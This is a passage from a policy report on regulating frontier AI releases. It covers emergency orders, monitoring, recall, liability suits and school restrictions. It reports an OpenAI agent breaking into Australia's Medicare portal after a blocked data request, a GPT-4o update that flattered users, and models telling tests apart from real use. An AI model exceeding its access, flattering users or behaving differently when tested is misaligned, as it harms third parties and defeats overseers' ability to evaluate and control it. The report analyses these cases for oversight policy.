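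Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Evaluators would need to be on a Commerce Department register, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. This clause would probably prevent a repeat of the June order against Anthropic's own models, so the company has a direct interest in it.

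A judge protects better against political abuse than a cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire. But a judge would probably be slower and know less about AI. One solution would be to let the secretary block a model's release for a few days and require a judge's agreement for any longer delay.

### How an emergency order would work

The bill with the most detailed procedure is *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the bill's definitions.

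The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can cover training and internal use as well as release, and it can be narrow, for example blocking only certain users or functions.

The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, so a model could stay blocked for 135 days, or several model generations by the standards of 2026, before the secretary had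 to renew the finding.

With one exception, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists. This lets the government act quickly, but the department that issued the order also hears the first appeal. The secretary must send Congress a copy of any order within three days. Only final orders, renewals and rescissions must be published, so the public might not learn for more than six weeks why a model had disappeared. Publishing a short notice on the first day, with the dangerous details removed, would fix this.

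The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A poor report would not by itself stop a release, but the organization would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

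The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill lets officials learn about more incidents than they can act on. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary would need to show a much larger danger to stop the model. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable, but probably nobody could have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

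The threshold also applies to each incident on its own. If criminals used a model to attack 100 hospitals separately and each attack caused $20 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. A better rule would also count repeated harm from the same weakness.

### Where the proposals stood in December

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's September record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on July 23. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, has to start again.

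Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, Trump announced a voluntary agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to the agreement, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the agreement morally binding, which means nobody can enforce it in court.

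Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November elections improve the chances of a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump could veto a bill, and in September he was still praising self-policing.

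### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company has trained a hosted model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model breaks into 8 of 10 simulated hospital networks when its safeguards are off. Skilled testers still get it to do so in 1 of 50 attempts when they are on. It gives acceptable answers to 960 of 1,000 test questions about content. The company plans to admit its first partners on March 1, 2027 and the public on March 15. The table shows what would probably happen under each regime.

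| | White House framework | Chinese registration | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The government may get access from January 30 | The company must register first | The company publishes a report on the model |
| What matters most | Hacking ability | The content of answers | An imminent catastrophe |
| Likely result | Officials ask for a delay, which the company may legally refuse | The model passes this test with 96% | The secretary may restrict the model if the evidence is strong enough |
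| If the company publishes the weights instead | No review | Registration applies to a public service, not to each downloaded copy | An order binds the company but cannot recall copies |

The Chinese review would let the model through despite the hacking risk. The White House framework would detect the risk, but the outcome would depend on how much the company feared the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could point out that an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would answer that a successful attack on one simulated hospital does not prove an imminent threat to 50 lives.

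A provisional order issued on March 3 could last until April 17, and a final order could last until July 16. The secretary could also block only the hacking functions and leave the rest of the model available, which seems best in this case. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it.

None of the three regimes would require the company to show by March 15 that its safeguards work against skilled attackers. The duty of care in the Senate draft comes closest, but only if officials ask for the proof before the release.

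### What companies and safety groups want

OpenAI wants one national standard in place of separate state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed that large states first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country instead of starting from nothing. But the state laws that now resemble each other are disclosure laws, so copying them would not give the government the power to stop a release.

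In August Anthropic supported mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Its October draft would override some state laws, and The Next Web reported that the company promised to rewrite that part after criticism. The more serious objection is that the draft sets the threshold so high that the government could rarely use its power. A court already guards against political misuse of that power, so the threshold doesn't need to be high to prevent it.

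Google proposes an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary safety audits. It also proposes updating existing laws to deal with child safety, copyright and jobs. The body could start quickly and hire people whom a government agency could not afford. However, the developer that most needs an audit could decline it.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open-weight models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders. This is a good argument against restricting weaker models. It is much less convincing for a model that can break into hospital computer systems, because defenders could use a hosted version while testers examined the weights.

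Safety groups want the government to set binding standards. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

The strongest objection to letting a government delay or block a release is that it would give more power to a government that has already taken two models offline without publishing its reasons. But this is a reason to require written findings, deadlines and court review, because the government can now apply pressure without any of them.

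## Monitoring, recall and liability after release

The power to halt a model is of little use if nobody notices the harm or if reports of it take months to reach someone who can act. Developers therefore have to prepare for failures before release.

### What to have ready on release day

| What is needed | Who should run it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer, and organizations that run agents on their own systems | Harm continues until a victim happens to notice |
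| A complaints channel | The developer, with an outside body for appeals | People who see a danger first can't get anyone to act |
| A duty to report | The developer reports; a regulator receives the reports and checks that victims know | Victims can't protect themselves, and nobody sees patterns across companies |
| A way to narrow or withdraw access | The developer operates it; a regulator or court can order its use | The only choice is between leaving everything on and shutting everything down |
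| Someone liable | The developer, and businesses for their own mistakes; courts decide | Victims bear the cost, and the company has less reason to prevent the next case |

Monitoring can fail even when a company knows what to look for. OpenAI had a system to catch people who open a new ChatGPT account after losing one for violent activity. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI admitted that the perpetrator of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used a second account. The company discovered that account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

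A developer also can't see everything an agent does inside a customer's network. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), recommends that organizations using agents log the agents' actions, set up alerts for unauthorized behavior and have a way to interrupt the agents.

Complaints channels often serve only customers. OpenAI's form for complaints under Australia's Online Safety Act, for example, is for users who live there. But people harmed through a product, such as the owner of a hacked server or the victim of a stalker, may never have used it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. According to Bloomberg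 Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs. A dated receipt for every complaint would make it easier to settle disputes over when a company was warned.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so this was not a failure of a released product. It is still the best-documented test of how news of an AI incident travels. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

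- **June 19.** The agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **August 12.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- **September 10.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
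- **September 11.** The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15.** They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
- **September 19.** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had learned of the breach by about this date, nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response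 to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 more it knew but did not tell Services Australia. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, and a reporting deadline the second. The government then lost another nine days. A national contact point staffed day and night would have been a better destination for the email than a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

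### Why the US deadlines might not have applied

If both limits had run from August 12, New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15 and California's 15 days on August 27. OpenAI's email came 26 days after the first date and 14 days after the second.

But neither limit clearly applied. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. California's law was in force, but an agent reading files on a statistics server probably doesn't count as any of its four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require actual harm.

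Even if the incident had been reportable, Australia might not have heard about it, because both laws direct reports to state authorities. A legal deadline for notifying victims would close this gap if it applied whether or not anyone was hurt. The deadline could be 72 hours from discovery, since someone else could use the same flaw to do more harm. Australia could include such a rule in the dedicated AI safety legislation its government plans for 2027.

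### Withdrawing a hosted model

To recall a car or a medicine, the manufacturer has to get the product back or repair it where it is. A hosted model stays with its developer, who can block one account, switch off one function, exclude a group such as children, return everyone to an earlier version, or withdraw the model completely. Waymo's recalls similarly took its cars off freeways but left them on city streets.

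Restoring an earlier version of a model is often the best emergency measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days, and ChatGPT kept working throughout. To do this, a developer must keep the old version ready and know that it doesn't have the same fault.

Withdrawing a model completely is harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested so strongly that the company soon gave paying customers access to the old model again. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages has more at stake than a user who has grown attached to one. Before relying on the model, the hospital should set up and practice a way of working without it, so that the regulator can order a withdrawal without worrying that the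 order itself will harm patients.

Withdrawing an AI agent does not undo the harm it has already done. If the agent broke into other people's systems, the developer still has to trace what it took, tell the owners and help them repair those systems.

Recall fails for open-weight models because the developer does not know who has copies and cannot change them. A car recall also needs the owners' cooperation, but registration records let the manufacturer write to each owner, and most owners want the defect fixed. Someone who uses a model to attack hospitals wants to keep the faulty version. Authorities can forbid banks and clinics to use the model, and they can prosecute attackers. The remaining defense is to strengthen the systems that attackers could use it against.

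### When a changed product needs a new decision

Repairs and ordinary updates both change the product, so a regulator has to let companies fix faults quickly without letting them win approval for one product and sell another.

The FDA can review planned changes to medical devices that use AI before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the FDA to review. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

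Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The company expects hospitals to buy two new types of scanner, so its plan allows it to retrain the program on images from those scanners. The new version must find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a test set the developers have not used for training, and do no worse for women or older patients. If it passes, the company records the results and sends hospitals the update without a new application. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version. A version that also detected tumors would need a new application, because the plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

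The FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, but only a few dozen appear to have had such a plan. A company has to predict its changes well enough to describe them in the original application, which is difficult even for a product with one purpose.

### Models that change every few weeks

The effects of an update are much harder to predict for a general-purpose model. A list of planned changes would have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro's unintended gain in hacking skill, so a plan for frontier models would have to set limits on an update's results instead of listing the changes in advance. The table shows how a regulator could divide the changes.

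| Change | New decision needed? |
|---|---|
| A stricter filter, or an urgent repair | No, but the company reports it |
| A retrained version that stays within agreed limits on hacking, cheating and harmful answers | No |
| Access to email, payments or other new tools | Yes |
| A product for a new group, such as children | Yes |
| A version that may have reached a higher danger level | Yes |
| Publication of the weights | Yes |

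The company should compare each update with the version the regulator approved. If it compares each one only with its predecessor, small losses can add up. Suppose the plan lets the rate of harmful answers rise by up to 5% per update. After 12 updates, the rate could be about 1.8 times the original (1.05^12), even though every update met the rule.

This approach depends on tests that reliably detect dangerous changes, but models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. The regulator should therefore repeat some tests without warning and set an expiry date for the plan, perhaps six months. With those additions, it could work for frequent updates within one family of models. It is a poor basis for approving a new generation, whose abilities nobody knows in advance. It would work much better for a single-purpose agent, such as one that books clinic appointments.

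### The lawsuits against OpenAI

A company can also be sued over a release that no regulator had to approve. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts.

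The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing its models to flatter users and make them dependent. The suits also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

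OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that it wants industry-wide rules. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the alleged incidents may predate its release. If so, there could be less need for new court orders, but the new protections would not excuse earlier false statements. In October, Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of these protections did not work as intended.

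*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. OpenAI will probably argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as free speech, but that argument is weaker against a claim about the company's own advertising. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta, which now owes $942 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. However, a company may be able to reduce its legal risk under these laws by promising less instead of making its product safer.

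The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict work on self-improving AI unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas filed its own suit on October 23 and went further. It wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). If Texas won the second demand, the lawsuit would create an approval requirement for OpenAI alone.

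Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits. In February a California court consolidated twelve of them, in which people claim that ChatGPT caused psychological harm to them or their relatives, partly by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) summarizes the claims. Four more people sued in San Francisco on October 14, a day after a mother filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

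### What courts have decided

Courts have so far ruled mostly on whether cases may continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead on claims of defective design and failure to warn. The judge left open whether a chatbot is legally a "product", and the parties settled before the court could decide. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, from early 2026, reports that the court in Raine v. OpenAI, one of the best-known suits, had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the harm.

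In April 2026 a federal court allowed a suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide to continue alongside a similar case in California. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the family's claim that ChatGPT confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the claim was true.

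Causation is likely to be the hardest question. A widow sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. This defense would be much weaker if the company's monitoring had flagged the conversations. If courts punished companies for what their monitoring found but not for failing to monitor, companies would therefore have a reason to monitor less closely. Legislators can avoid this by requiring monitoring.

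### Liability in place of approval

There is a good case for relying on liability rather than approval before release. Courts judge harm that has already occurred, so nobody has to predict the effects of a new model. Companies can release products quickly and choose their own precautions. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that no disclosure law covers.

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. In simple terms:

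expected payment = q × min(H, A)

Here H is the harm, A is the most the company can pay, and q is the chance that a court makes it pay. The figures in the following cases are invented, except for the large company's value, which is the $1.4 trillion that Texas gives for OpenAI.

| Harm | H | A | q | Expected payment as a share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | $10 million | $1.4 trillion | 50% | 50% |
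| Bad tax advice that costs 10 million people $30 each | $300 million | $1.4 trillion | 5% | 5% |
| A cyberattack using a small developer's model | $50 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 2% |
| A global catastrophe | $5 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 100% | 28% |

In the tax case, the harm is spread across so many people that most victims lose too little to sue. State suits help because penalties can depend on the number of violations instead of each person's loss. Texas is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, so misleading 100,000 people could cost as much as $1 billion. Class actions help in a similar way.

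The damages in the last two cases are too large for the company to pay. A small developer risks only what it owns, however much damage its model does. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for compensation and give insurers their own reason to inspect the safeguards, but no insurer can cover a catastrophe on the scale of the world economy. Even the 28% is optimistic, because the company's value would collapse after such an event.

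A lawsuit for compensation over the Medicare breach would cost OpenAI almost nothing, because the agent's behavior was alarming but did little measurable damage. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. This would make companies take near misses seriously. But a court, like a regulator, would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened.

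Lawsuits are also slow. Those filed in October 2026 may take years, and OpenAI will release many more models in that time. A settlement can end a case without establishing what went wrong, and any safety measures in it bind only the companies that sign it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied that "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Altman is right that a useful product can be worth releasing even if it sometimes causes harm, but compensating people after they are harmed does not give them a say in whether to take the risk.

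Liability is therefore a reasonable main safeguard for harms that are limited, traceable and possible to compensate, such as bad advice to an identifiable customer. It cannot replace a checkpoint before release for a model that could cause a catastrophe or whose weights the developer plans to publish.

### School restrictions

Public bodies that cannot stop a release can still decide whether to allow a product in places they run. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

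A school district can restrict a chatbot within weeks, without proving in court that it is dangerous, and can reverse the decision if better evidence appears. It also answers to local voters. But it can only restrict use in its schools' classrooms and on their devices and networks. Students can still use a chatbot for homework, and families with money can pay for a better one. A blanket restriction may also block tools that would help some students, such as those with disabilities.

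The two districts could make their restrictions more useful by saying what evidence they would need to lift them. They could, for example, allow one tutoring program in 20 schools but not in 20 similar ones, and compare what students can do on their own after a year. Companies that want to sell to a million or more students would then have a reason to take part in the trial and share their data. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices can set similar conditions when they buy AI systems, without waiting for a national law.
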